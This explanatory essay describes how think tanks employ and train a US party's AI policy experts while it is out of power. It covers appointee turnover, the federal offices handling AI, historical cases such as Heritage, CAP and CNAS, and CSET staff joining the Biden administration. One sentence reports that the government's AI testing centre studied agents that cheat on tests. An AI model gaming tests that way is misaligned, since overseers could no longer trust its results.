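# Think tanks as a home for AI policy experts of the party out of power

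## Why does a party out of power need to keep policy experts?

Political appointees are officials chosen by a US president's team, unlike career civil servants, who stay on from one president to the next. When the White House changes party, nearly all the appointees leave, and the losing party's specialists in tax, defence or artificial intelligence (AI) need other jobs until it wins again, at least four years later. Many have traditionally gone to think tanks, which are non-profit research bodies that try to inform or shape public policy, or to advocacy groups, which mainly press for particular policies.

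A party's bench is the people it could appoint to policy jobs if it took office, together with the institutions that employ them in the meantime. The bench matters most when the party is out of power, meaning it does not hold the presidency. A party that controls both chambers of Congress can still be out of power in this sense, because the president fills these jobs.

*Think Tanks and Governance in the United States*, a survey of the scholarship, reviews many definitions of "think tank" and finds no consensus. Many of the think tanks relevant here are formally nonpartisan, so calling one Democratic-aligned or Republican-aligned means that it is close to the party through its staff, mission or funding.

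### The jobs that change hands

A new president has more than 4,000 positions to fill, over 1,300 of which need Senate consent, according to Brookings' *Assessing President Trump's second-term staffing record* (2026). Nobody has an exact figure. The Congressional Research Service counted roughly 3,700 political appointees in *Presidential Transitions* (2024). The Center for Presidential Transition's *Presidential appointments are hard to track and growing* reports 1,340 Senate-confirmed posts on one scholar's list and 1,093 on the government's website. The website relies on agencies to report their own posts and misses many part-time boards.

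The appointments come in four kinds, which the Partnership for Public Service describes in *The Politicization of Federal Leadership*:

- Senate-confirmed appointees head the departments and most agencies, and fill the layers just below, down to assistant secretary.
- Other presidential appointees need no confirmation. About two thirds of them sit on commissions, councils and boards. The rest advise or administer inside the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices that serves the president directly.
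- Non-career members of the Senior Executive Service work among the government's top managers, most of whom are career officials. There were 770 of them in January 2026.
- Schedule C appointees are the chiefs of staff, policy advisers and confidential assistants who work for the people above. There were 1,835 in January 2026, more than at any time in the previous 40 years.

A young specialist in chip exports or model testing is much more likely to enter government as a Schedule C adviser than as an assistant secretary, so a party that kept only its well-known experts would leave most of the appointed jobs empty.

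Most appointees step down when their president does. Barack Obama did keep George W. Bush's defence secretary, Robert Gates, and members of some regulatory boards serve fixed terms that span administrations. But those terms have become less secure. By Brookings' count, Donald Trump fired or tried to fire 18 board and commission members in the first year of his second term, although Congress had protected them from removal without cause.

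Turnover on this scale is unusual outside the United States. Most countries have a few dozen to a few hundred political appointees, according to the Partnership for Public Service, and leave the rest of the work to career staff. American presidents also rely on career staff, but the next one will have fewer. The career ranks of the Senior Executive Service shrank from 8,127 at the end of Joe Biden's presidency to 5,837 in January 2026. The Trump administration has also created Schedule G, a new class of political appointment that has no legal cap and that the Partnership's totals leave out. A Democrat taking office in 2029 could therefore need more appointees than Biden did, and would have fewer experienced officials already in government.

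A party out of power needs to start looking for policy experts before the election, because the transition from election to inauguration lasts only about eleven weeks. In the transition before his second term, Trump announced 163 personnel choices, up from 72 before his first, and he sent the Senate 66 nominations on Inauguration Day. Brookings gives much of the credit to outside organisations that had spent months recruiting, vetting and training candidates. Some of the increase must also have come from Trump having been president before and already having people he trusted.

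### The offices that deal with AI

The AI risk expertise a government needs is working knowledge of dangerous AI capabilities, model testing and security, export controls on chips, and the government's tools for dealing with these issues. Four federal offices matter most for this expertise.

- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president. Congress set it up in 1976 as a source of scientific and technological judgment on major federal policies, as Blevins (2023) recounts in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*. It also coordinates science policy across agencies and helps the budget office review research spending. It does not regulate anyone.
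- The National Security Council brings the foreign-policy and security departments together so that the president hears all of them. Which countries may buy advanced American chips is the sort of question that several departments have a stake in, and the council is where they argue it out. Since 2025 Marco Rubio has run it while also serving as secretary of state, an arrangement last tried under Richard Nixon.
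- The Commerce Department's AI testing centre examines models for risks to national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems and works on voluntary standards. Its current name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. Its remit appears in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST being the standards institute that houses it.
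- The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, controls exports of "dual-use" technology, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. The Future of Life Institute's *Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)* lists semiconductors among them. In 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on customers who never take delivery of a chip and instead use advanced American computing remotely, from data centres abroad.

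Authority over AI was still moving between offices in late 2026. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with the vice president and the treasury secretary as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Eight days later, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the OSTP director and the national cyber director. Reuters relied on an account in The Information that cited a White House official. A party out of power cannot be sure which offices will hold this authority when it returns, so it has reason to train people in the subject rather than for a particular office.

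### What an outside institution can supply

An institution outside government can pay the out-of-power party's policy experts, give them time to write plans, keep them in contact with colleagues, train junior staff, and vet candidates for office.

Policy experts who lose their government jobs first need a salary. Troy (2012), a former deputy secretary of Health and Human Services who had held posts at several think tanks, observed in *Devaluing the Think Tank* that some serve as "governments-in-waiting", employing former officials who hope to return to office. He also described the concerns of Ken Baer, a speechwriter for Al Gore who was out of a job in 2001 along with the rest of the Clinton administration. Baer complained that Republicans had created plenty of Washington posts for their displaced experts, partly because those experts felt unwelcome in universities, while Democrats had relied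 on universities, which he thought had drifted away from public life. He warned that if nobody hired the Clinton people soon, they would take lucrative corporate jobs and the party would lose them. This worry helped lead to the creation of the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-aligned think tank, in 2003.

A think tank fellow can spend six months on a draft executive order, working out which statute supports it, which agency would carry it out and who would sue. Serving officials don't have that much time. Sometimes the result is a whole policy programme, like the one the conservative Heritage Foundation compiled for Ronald Reagan in 1980.

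Policy experts out of office also need contact with people in government, though this need is easier to overlook. *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States* lists bringing together experts from inside and outside government, to float proposals and build consensus, as one of the roles of think tanks. Without these meetings, a former official's expertise goes out of date fairly quickly, because they are also a way to learn what has changed at the old agency and who there is good at their job.

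The same survey lists identifying and training policy analysts among those roles. A party that spends four or eight years out of power can't train people in their twenties as special assistants in government. They have to learn the work elsewhere, or the party will be short of deputies a decade later.

Vetting means checking candidates before an election and keeping the results in a personnel database, from which a new administration can make appointments quickly. Each team chooses its own criteria, and Brookings found that Trump's put loyalty above everything else in 2025. Despite the advance work, the White House withdrew 54 nominations in its first year, compared with 14 in Biden's first year. Brookings blames a presidential personnel office that had not vetted its nominees thoroughly. A database therefore speeds up nominations, but Senate confirmation depends on what the vetting covered.

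The case for think tanks is that one employer in Washington can provide all five at once. None of the five strictly requires a think tank. A law firm pays better, and a university may leave more time for writing.

### Why AI is a harder case

All of this would apply equally to farm policy, but each of the five services is harder to provide in AI policy, starting with the supply of people.

Few people understand both AI and how government works. The direct evidence of this shortage is thin. Smith (2026) reported that the testing centre publicly called for AI experts in March 2026, but agencies advertise for staff all the time. The centre's trouble keeping a director is stronger evidence, though politics may explain it just as well as scarcity. The Associated Press reported that the administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days; his successor resigned after a few months,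 and the head of NIST has filled in since (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If one employee costs $250,000 in pay and overheads, that would pay for forty people and leave nothing for computers. AI companies recruit from the same small pool, so the corporate jobs that Baer worried about in 2001 are a bigger draw in AI than in most fields.

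Experts' knowledge of AI also goes out of date within months. A tax lawyer can sit out a presidential term and return to a largely familiar tax code. But someone who left the government's AI work in January 2025 has since missed the remote-access rule, a voluntary safety pact between Trump and the leading companies, and two name changes at the testing centre, which was founded under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The technology has changed at least as much. Companies now deploy many models as agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, and the centre's researchers have written about agents that cheat on tests. An expert who spends four years out of power without working on current systems will still understand how government works, but not the current state of the technology it is supposed to govern.

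Experts who leave government also lose early access to the strongest AI models. Companies control these models, and the government sees them early only because the companies agree to it. In May 2026 the testing centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements let it evaluate models before the public can use them, as CIO Dive reported. An official who leaves the centre for a think tank loses that access and will usually first see a new model when the public does. Unlike a former tax official, who can still read the whole tax code from a think tank, a former model tester has to rely largely on what the companies publish. The centre stopped releasing its reports in 2026, so there is less government material to compare with what the companies say.

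### Who has been out of power since 2017

The White House has changed party at each of the last two presidential elections, so each party has recently looked after displaced experts.

| Period | President | Party out of power |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 to January 2021 | Donald Trump (Republican) | Democrats |
| January 2021 to January 2025 | Joe Biden (Democrat) | Republicans |
| Since January 2025 | Donald Trump (Republican) | Democrats |

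During the Republicans' four years out of the White House, OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and the federal government made its first large effort on AI risk. The Democrats will be out of the White House until January 2029 at the earliest.

The midterm elections of November 2026 did not change that, although Democrats won both chambers of Congress, as NPR reported in *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). They had at least 258 of the 435 House seats by 22 November, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). In the Senate, which Republicans had held 53–47, Democrats will have a 56–44 majority, counting two independents who sit with them.

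From January 2027, Senate Democrats can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and refuse to confirm Trump's nominees. A former Senate staffer quoted in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* (Stevenson, 2026) expects the chamber to consider almost none of those nominees over the next two years. Trump keeps his veto and his power to make appointments, so a Democratic expert on AI risk still cannot get a political post in any of the four offices unless his team offers one. But committee chairs will want staff who can understand a model evaluation or an export licence, and some of the party's experts may be back on a government payroll well before 2029.

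## How have think tanks returned experts to government in the past?

In 1960 the Brookings Institution became the first think tank to plan a presidential transition. It worked out what a new president would have to do first and which posts he should fill soonest, and offered the results to both Richard Nixon and John F. Kennedy, along with free office space and the use of its library. Brown (2012) recounts in *Presidential transitions and think tanks* that Brookings kept advising both parties in this way for a generation. By 1980 many conservatives thought Brookings leaned left, and they had their own think tank.

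### Heritage and the Reagan administration

The Heritage Foundation grew out of a complaint that a study had reached Congress too late. In 1971 the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), then the leading conservative think tank, sent congressional offices a study of a planned supersonic airliner a few days after the Senate had voted on whether to fund it. Paul Weyrich, an aide to a Republican senator, called AEI's president to ask why the study hadn't come earlier, and the president said AEI had not wanted to affect the vote. According to Troy, Weyrich and a fellow aide, Ed Feulner, saw no purpose for such research other than influencing votes, and their plans led to the creation of Heritage in 1973.

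For the 1980 election, Heritage organised dozens of scholars, interest-group officials and think tank researchers to write *Mandate for Leadership*, which made more than 2,000 recommendations. Ronald Reagan gave the plans to his department heads and hired many of the people who had written them, according to E. J. Fagan, a political scientist who studied Heritage and three other partisan think tanks for his book *The Thinkers*. Fagan, interviewed by Grossmann (2024) in *How think tanks drive polarization and policy*, did not say how many were hired. Heritage has repeated the exercise for every presidential election since, including 2024, when it was called Project 2025.

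By the end of Reagan's second term, his administration had adopted more than 60% of the 2,000 proposals, according to Troy. This is limited evidence of influence, because any conservative list that long would overlap with what a conservative president already planned to do. Reagan had already campaigned on the most famous proposal, the across-the-board tax cut. The percentage also counts a small change to an environmental rule the same as a new tax code. Heritage's own analysis produced a similar figure in January 2018, finding that Donald Trump had enacted nearly two thirds of its recommendations, as ProPublica's *Think Tanks* notes.

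Fagan has a better argument for Heritage's importance. Milton Friedman, Friedrich Hayek and the magazine *National Review* were making the case for American conservatism 20 to 30 years before it had much effect on government. He thinks the movement lacked people who could write the plan, draft the order and then do the job. He doubts that Reagan could have governed as he did without Heritage and a few similar institutions. Nobody can test that claim, but it does at least explain the delay.

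### Founding a think tank after a defeat

Troy sums up the later history as "lose an election, gain a think tank". Dozens of senior people leave every outgoing administration wanting to stay in policy. Established institutions have room for only a few of them, and many would rather run their own organization.

The Democrats' first big success of this kind came from a small think tank, the Progressive Policy Institute, which typically had fewer than ten scholars. After the party's defeats in 1980 and 1984, moderates formed the Democratic Leadership Council, an advocacy group, which created the institute in 1989 after a third defeat. Bill Clinton had chaired the council, and when he won in 1992, at least four people from the two organisations went to work for him: Al From, William Galston, Elaine Kamarck and Bruce Reed. He also adopted several of the institute's ideas, including the national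 service programme AmeriCorps. On welfare, Troy thinks the institute mattered mainly because it gave Clinton Democratic backing for work incentives, which became an important part of the 1996 welfare law.

Republicans leaving office in 1993 founded two groups. William Kristol, who had been Vice President Dan Quayle's chief of staff, ran the Project for the Republican Future, which faxed memos to party leaders attacking Clinton's health plan. It closed in 1995. Former education secretary William Bennett, former congressman Jack Kemp and former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick founded Empower America, which lasted until a merger in 2004. It trained Pete Wehner and the speechwriter Michael Gerson, both future aides to George W. Bush.

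George W. Bush found most of his better-known advisers at older institutions. In April 1998, while still governor of Texas, he spent nearly four hours with scholars at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, and about a dozen of them joined his campaign. The group grew to more than 100 experts, according to *An Uphill Battle* (Abelson, 2020). Condoleezza Rice of Hoover became national security adviser, and Lawrence Lindsey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) became the president's chief economic aide. By then, the Republicans had been out of power for eight years. An endowed institution like AEI can keep a scholar for that long, but a group created to fight one president's bills may not last.

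The Center for American Progress (CAP) did much more to staff an administration. John Podesta, Clinton's former chief of staff, started it in 2003 as a progressive answer to Heritage. A Heritage executive told Fagan that Heritage had informally advised on setting it up. By 2008 CAP had a budget of $27 million and claimed 180 staff. That summer Barack Obama picked Podesta to lead his transition planning, and CAP began work on a book of recommendations, *Change for America*. Brown reports that dozens of the book's contributors joined the transition teams, and that Obama then hired several of them for the White House and other key posts.

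Roughly a third of CAP's staff joined the administration. If CAP had 180 staff, that is about 60 people, a large loss for a think tank but fewer than one in fifty of the political posts that a president fills. Obama also created an office for social entrepreneurship, as CAP had proposed, and Michele Jolin, a CAP affiliate, became its senior adviser. He did not create the National Energy Council that CAP had also proposed. Brown's article originally reported that he had, and the editors had to correct it, which shows that even specialists can overestimate a think tank's influence.

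In 2007 Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence and foreign-policy think tank, with Podesta's help. By late 2008 *The Wall Street Journal* was calling it a "top farm team" for the new administration. Flournoy became under secretary of defence for policy, and Campbell became assistant secretary of state for East Asia. Abelson lists three members of CNAS's board of advisers who also took senior posts: Susan Rice as ambassador to the United Nations, James Steinberg as deputy secretary of state, and Wendy Sherman as an under secretary of state. For its size and age, CNAS was more successful at placing people in government than any other think tank in this history.

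The pattern Troy described has continued. Former Trump officials started three think tanks soon after the 2020 defeat, and Democrats founded the Searchlight Institute after losing in 2024. But two of the most successful think tanks don't fit the pattern well. Heritage opened in 1973, a few months after Nixon won 49 states. CNAS opened just after the Democrats took back Congress, when they had good reason to expect to win the presidency next. People seem to found think tanks when they expect to win as well as after they lose. Those founded in expectation of winning may be better placed to supply officials, because their founders are planning for particular jobs.

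### Troy's warning about research

Troy also warns that as think tanks multiplied, from about 45 after the Second World War to about 1,800 by 2012, newer ones became more partisan because they had to stand out. Television rewarded quick, confident comment. Donors increasingly funded short projects and wanted to see results. CAP spent about 40% of its resources on communications and outreach in 2008, eight times what was typical of liberal policy organisations.

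As a rough measure of the change, Troy reports that 53% of scholars held doctorates at a sample of think tanks founded before 1960, compared with 23% at those founded from 1960 to 1980 and 13% at those founded later. He concedes that people can do excellent policy work without a doctorate, and the newer institutions may have needed other skills. CAP's Wonk Room blog is a more worrying example. It often criticised the war in Afghanistan under Bush, but went five months without a story about it once Obama was running the war along similar lines.

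More recent scholarship mostly supports him. Albert's *Partisan Policy Networks* (2025) finds that many research organisations have turned from nonpartisan producers of information into party allies, and that their networks often produce poorly informed policy. Fagan's findings are less uniform. He compared think tanks' factual claims with those of neutral experts such as the Congressional Budget Office. Heritage and CAP differed from the experts in nearly every case, each in its own party's direction. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a progressive think tank that a former Carter official founded in the early 1980s, never differed from them. It accepted their numbers and added its own view of who would suffer from a bill.

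When Congress was debating climate bills in the late 2000s, Heritage estimated what they would cost the economy, assuming that wind and solar power would be as expensive in 2020 as in 2010. By Fagan's recollection, this overstated the cost of wind and solar about eightfold. An official who brings that estimate into government is worse prepared than one who brings nothing, because colleagues will assume that somebody has checked it. So even if a party keeps all its experts employed for four years, they may return to government having mostly practised arguing.

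### People, ideas or justification

Think tanks could supply a new administration with officials, with proposals it would not otherwise have had, or with respectable reasons for what it had already decided to do. Most accounts don't distinguish between these roles, although the evidence for each is quite different.

The Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law of 2010, is the best-documented case of think tanks bringing ideas into government. Heritage designed its central mechanism in the late 1980s: everyone must buy insurance, the government subsidises those who can't afford it, and insurers must accept everybody. Republican senators proposed a version in the 1990s, and Mitt Romney later based his Massachusetts health reform on it. At CAP, the former Senate Democratic leader Tom Daschle spent much of four years turning the idea into something Democrats would support. When the party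 lost its sixtieth Senate seat in early 2010 and the bill seemed bound to fail, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities sent the White House a memo on how to finish it through budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority. The memo's writers had recently worked in Congress's budget and research offices.

Heritage opposed the law that its own framework had made possible. Obama nominated Daschle, who had written the plan, as health secretary, but the nomination failed, so the plan reached government without him. A party could therefore lose many of its experts and still use their work, provided that someone had written it down in enough detail. Fagan thinks every stage would have gone differently without think tanks. That seems right for the reconciliation memo but is less clear for the basic framework, because Massachusetts had already put it into practice by 2009.

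Between 1973 and 2017, the number of times Fagan's four think tanks testified in Congress rose and fell almost exactly in line with party polarisation in the following Congress. Fagan calls the fit too close to be believable as cause and effect, since donors, interest groups and the parties' regional bases were also changing. He also finds that think tanks rarely decide what Congress works on. They prepare solutions and wait for a problem they can attach them to. Of the four, only Heritage shifted its research from year to year to match what Congress was about to debate.

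Think tanks' role in justifying policy is easiest to see when the politician's position came first. During his 2016 campaign, Trump cited a poll about American Muslims' views of violence from the Center for Security Policy, a hawkish think tank. Abelson writes that Trump relied on it in part to defend his travel ban. The Progressive Policy Institute's endorsement of welfare reform also served at least partly as justification. Abelson considers legitimacy the most valuable thing a think tank can give a candidate, often worth more than donations. Thomas Medvetz, one of the scholars whom James McGann reviews in *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States*, goes further and regards think tanks more as a way to gather authority from universities, politics, business and the media than as a distinct kind of organisation. On that view, a fellowship helps displaced officials mostly by making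 them look like independent experts.

Andrew Rich, a political scientist whom Troy quotes, found that officials had come to trust experts in general less because many newer think tanks had known ideologies and eagerly sought publicity. If he is right, each new partisan think tank makes a think tank position a slightly weaker credential.

Think tanks depend on a president who wants what they offer. In 1997 Abelson and Carberry proposed a model in which candidates with strong convictions and little Washington experience, like Reagan, should rely on think tanks most, while insiders with weaker convictions, like George H. W. Bush, should need them least. The model wrongly implied that Trump would rely heavily on think tanks in 2016, and Abelson admits that it left out presidents who don't care for expert advice. Several Heritage staff joined Trump's transition team, but Abelson describes the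 revolving door between think tanks and government as almost at a standstill in the administration's first months. In Trump's second term, however, Heritage and two allied institutes supplied many officials, according to the French institute Ifri (2025).

Partisan think tanks have also concentrated on the subjects their parties care about. In Fagan's data, conservatives wrote most about foreign policy, and progressives about health, welfare, education and the environment. Both sides largely ignored science and technology. Congress had its own advisers on technology until 1995, when a new Republican majority abolished the Office of Technology Assessment and cut other research staff. Think tank testimony then rose sharply, but the think tanks that gained from the change did not specialise in technology. The institutions that had returned health and defence experts to government for decades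 therefore had much less to offer computing experts.

### Counting alumni in office

The nearest thing to a measurement of the share of appointees who come from think tanks covers Trump's first term. The news organisation ProPublica searched appointees' former employers for 35 conservative policy groups in Washington. Its *How You Can Use Trump Town* reports that at least 125 of the 2,684 appointees in its database had worked for one. By comparison, at least 254 appointees in the same data had ties to Trump's 2016 campaign, according to a ProPublica story that CT Mirror republished.

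Many more people appear to enter administrations from Congress than from think tanks. Kiplinger's *Obama Administration Stocked With Hill Vets* cites a *National Journal* survey of Obama's early appointees. *Presidential Capacity* (Lowande and Birdsong, 2024) traced 5,701 people who worked in the White House between 1995 and 2024 and matched them against congressional payrolls.

| Officials counted | Earlier employer | Share | Source |
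|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's first-term appointees | 35 conservative policy groups | about 5% | ProPublica |
| Trump's first-term appointees | Trump's 2016 campaign | about 9% | CT Mirror |
| Obama's early appointees | Congress | about 33% | Kiplinger |
| White House staff, 1995–2024 | Congress | 13%, probably nearer 24% | Lowande and Birdsong |

These figures cover different administrations and different kinds of job, so comparisons between them are rough. Trump's first term was also probably a low point for think tanks. For Obama's transition, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nonprofit Leaders Tapped for Transition Team* (2008) counted more than 20 people from non-profits, foundations and think tanks on the teams that reviewed federal agencies. Abelson puts the teams' total membership at 135, which would make the share about one in seven, though these roles were temporary and were not appointments.

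The number of think tank staff found in government also depends on when they are counted. ProPublica found at least eight people from Heritage among Trump's early hires in March 2017 (*Meet Hundreds of Officials Trump Has Quietly Installed Across Government*). It counted at least 25 in a story that CT Mirror carried, and 36 by the last update of its database in October 2019. Lowande and Birdsong found a similar pattern among White House staff. In every administration they studied, campaign experience was most common in the first year and the share of staff with earlier government jobs then grew every year, so former officials may have to wait for campaign workers to leave.

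Judging by the names, even 5% seems too high as a measure of experts. Heritage's list includes four interns, a staff accountant, a scheduler and a manager of email, and fewer than half the people on it had job titles that suggest policy research. AEI's list includes Betsy DeVos, the education secretary, who had been a trustee. The list for the Center for Strategic and International Studies includes Rex Tillerson, also a trustee, who came to the State Department from running ExxonMobil. Elaine Chao, the transportation secretary, appears under both Heritage and the Hudson Institute. She is unlikely to have owed her job to a fellowship, since she had already been George W. Bush's labour secretary for eight years and her husband led the Senate's Republicans.

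Chao's case is an example of the selection problem, which affects every count of this kind. Think tanks like to hire the people a president is likely to appoint, and those people like to work at think tanks. Suppose that 100 officials lose their jobs. Sixty who want to return to government join think tanks, and forty who don't want to return join law firms. When their party wins again, it appoints thirty of the sixty and two of the forty. Think tanks seem to have raised a person's chances of being appointed from 5% to 50%. But if just as many of the sixty would have been appointed from law firms, the think tanks made no difference.

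The same doubt applies to CNAS. Campbell, Flournoy, Rice, Steinberg and Sherman had all served in the Clinton administration, and CNAS was less than two years old when Obama won. Abelson also counts Rice as a Brookings scholar, so her appointment as ambassador could be credited to both think tanks. For a survey in 2000, Brookings' *What Past and Potential Appointees Say* chose six groups from which presidents were likely to recruit, one of which was scholars at nine leading think tanks.

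A fairer test would take everyone who left government on the same day, match people of similar rank and ambition, and compare those who went to think tanks with those who did not. None of the counts above does this. The test should also measure more than appointments, because a think tank that keeps experts out of the corporate jobs Ken Baer worried about is useful even if the next president would have known their names anyway. Think tanks probably make the most difference for junior people. Flournoy could have returned to the Pentagon from almost anywhere, but a transition team has no reason to know of a 28-year-old former special assistant unless somebody has kept that person working on the subject.

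## How did AI experts reach the Biden White House?

The think tanks that had supplied staff to earlier administrations employed few computing specialists. When Joe Biden took office in January 2021, several of his AI staff came instead from a research centre founded two years earlier.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in January 2019, halfway through Donald Trump's first term. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded largely by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave $55 million over five years to start it. (The foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.) Georgetown's announcement, *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, described the centre as a source of nonpartisan analysis on AI and national security.

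CSET's researchers studied chip supply chains, China's technology industry, cybersecurity and military uses of AI. From the start, the centre also meant to prepare staff, students and affiliates for important policy jobs, though nobody said which party they would serve. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the funder's account of the grant, lists this as the third of three goals that CSET had set itself.

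CSET's founding team knew the government well. Jason Matheny, the director, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Dewey Murdick had worked at the Department of Homeland Security, William Hannas at the CIA, and Michael Sulmeyer on cyber policy at the Pentagon. Helen Toner came from Open Philanthropy itself. By 2021 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. Murdick credited its funding, which let researchers choose important topics without producing something for a donor every few months, whereas Troy had complained that think tank donors wanted the opposite.

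Open Philanthropy feared that CSET might bring on heavy regulation of AI too early, and it wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the White House in March 2021. That August the foundation gave CSET another $38.9 million, which brought its grants to the centre to almost $102 million. It may have trusted Murdick, who took over, but Matheny's move was also consistent with CSET's work of training people for government.

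### Four people from CSET

Matheny took three posts at once, according to *Former IARPA Head Lands Three New White House Tech Roles*: a deputy assistant to the president, a deputy director of OSTP, and the National Security Council's coordinator for technology. He left in June 2022 and became head of the RAND Corporation, a large nonpartisan research institution, the next month.

At least three of his CSET colleagues also joined the administration.

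| Person | Before CSET | At CSET | Under Biden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Director of IARPA | Founding director | Three White House posts, 2021–2022 |
| Tarun Chhabra | Obama's National Security Council staff, then Brookings | Senior fellow | Senior director for technology at the National Security Council, later its technology coordinator |
| Ben Buchanan | Researcher on AI and cybersecurity at Harvard | Faculty fellow, later head of the CyberAI project | Director at the National Security Council, then White House special adviser for AI |
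| Saif Khan | Lawyer at technology companies | Research fellow on chips | Director at the National Security Council, then counsellor to the commerce secretary |

Only Chhabra fits the usual picture of an expert waiting for his party to return to power. According to the Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Tarun Chhabra*, he left the White House in 2017, when Barack Obama did, and went to Brookings and then CSET. He returned to the White House in 2021. Brookings lists him and the China specialist Rush Doshi among its fellows who joined Biden.

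Matheny had served governments of both parties. CSET's *Jason Matheny* says he co-led a White House plan for AI research in 2016 and sat on a White House AI committee created in 2018, under Trump. Buchanan was an academic. Khan had been an intellectual-property lawyer at companies including Hewlett-Packard, according to his biography from ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory. A transition team would have had little reason to look for Khan before he began publishing on semiconductors. CSET gave him, and probably Buchanan, the time and the public record to become a plausible official, rather than just keeping an existing expert employed.

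This also helps explain how a formally nonpartisan centre came to supply staff to a Democratic administration. CSET had spent two years gathering people who knew both AI and national security when a Democrat won the 2020 election. Its main subject, technological competition with China, was not a partisan issue. If Trump had won, Matheny might well have served him again, though Chhabra seems much less likely to have done so.

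### Borrowing a professor

Buchanan entered government on loan from Georgetown rather than as an ordinary political appointee. Matheny borrowed him under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets federal agencies exchange staff with other institutions. The Washington Examiner established this in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), using records it obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

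The current rules are in the government's online code of regulations, under eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*. An assignment to a federal agency works like this:

1. The person must already have spent at least 90 days in a career position at an eligible employer. Universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and some non-profits are eligible. Companies are not. A think tank that stands alone has to show an agency its founding documents and get certified, while an accredited university does not, so CSET's place inside Georgetown made things easier.
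2. The person, the employer and the agency sign a written agreement.
3. The agency can appoint the person but nearly always takes them on a "detail", which means that they remain an employee of the home institution. They may still supervise federal staff.
4. The home institution usually goes on paying the salary and benefits. The agency repays all, some or none of the cost, depending on what the two have negotiated.
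5. The assignment can last two years, with an extension of up to two more. After four continuous years the person must go back to the home institution for at least 12 months. Either side can end the arrangement early, and it ends automatically if the person loses the job at home.

In Buchanan's case, Georgetown paid him and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

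A professor on a detail still has a job to return to when the president leaves office. The Act therefore solves part of the problem the Center for American Progress was founded to address, at least for people with secure university posts. It doesn't help a Schedule C adviser who came straight from a campaign.

Staff borrowed from other institutions are still bound by federal ethics rules, which Cusick (2006) set out for agencies in *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary* when he was director of the Office of Government Ethics. Somebody on a detail may not work on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of their home institution, unless the agency grants a waiver. People on full leave from a university are exempt when they work on general policies that affect their university only as one of many. After leaving government, former detailees can never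 represent anyone else before it on a specific case, such as a contract or grant, in which they played a substantial part. Those senior enough also face a one-year ban on lobbying their old agency. A person who fills an established senior position has to file a public financial disclosure report, while someone with ad hoc duties usually does not.

Federal law normally makes it a crime for an outsider to pay an official for government work. Cusick explains that the Act makes an exception by expressly allowing the home institution to pay. The conflict-of-interest rules he describes cover that institution's interests, but not those of a foundation that funds it or a company in which the foundation's donor has invested. While Buchanan was on loan, the rules therefore treated Georgetown's financial interests, but not Moskovitz's, as his own.

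Nobody knows how many people agencies have borrowed. In 1997, the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, stopped requiring agencies to send it copies of the agreements. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), an audit by Congress's watchdog, found that the office lacked complete data and recommended that it collect them, but the office disagreed. At the four agencies the auditors examined, borrowed staff made up less than 1% of the civilian workforce in any year.

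### How much of the policy was theirs?

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. These controls are the policy most strongly connected to CSET. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank, called them "a genuine landmark".

In WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, recalled a breakfast at which Chhabra and Matheny told him they were planning something big and would need his help. The White House wanted to restrict more products than Commerce did, and several former officials told WIRED that Chhabra's bureaucratic skill and determination were central to getting it done. Matheny had already left by the time the rule came out. According to the Washington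 Examiner, Semafor named Buchanan as one of the key architects.

Khan had written about semiconductors before he went to work on them at the National Security Council. CSET's *Saif Khan* lists papers on the semiconductor supply chain, on the history of export controls, and on how the United States and its allies could jointly restrict chips and chipmaking equipment. He brought his research into government himself, whereas Tom Daschle's health plan reached it without him. That doesn't show that Khan's papers caused the rule, because other officials were working on the same question. They included Thomas Krueger, who handled export controls at the council from 2020, before anyone from CSET arrived with Biden. Nearly all of this evidence comes from interviews and biographies, in which people tend to remember their own side's contribution. The records that the Examiner obtained show how Matheny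 hired Buchanan, but not who wrote which part of the controls.

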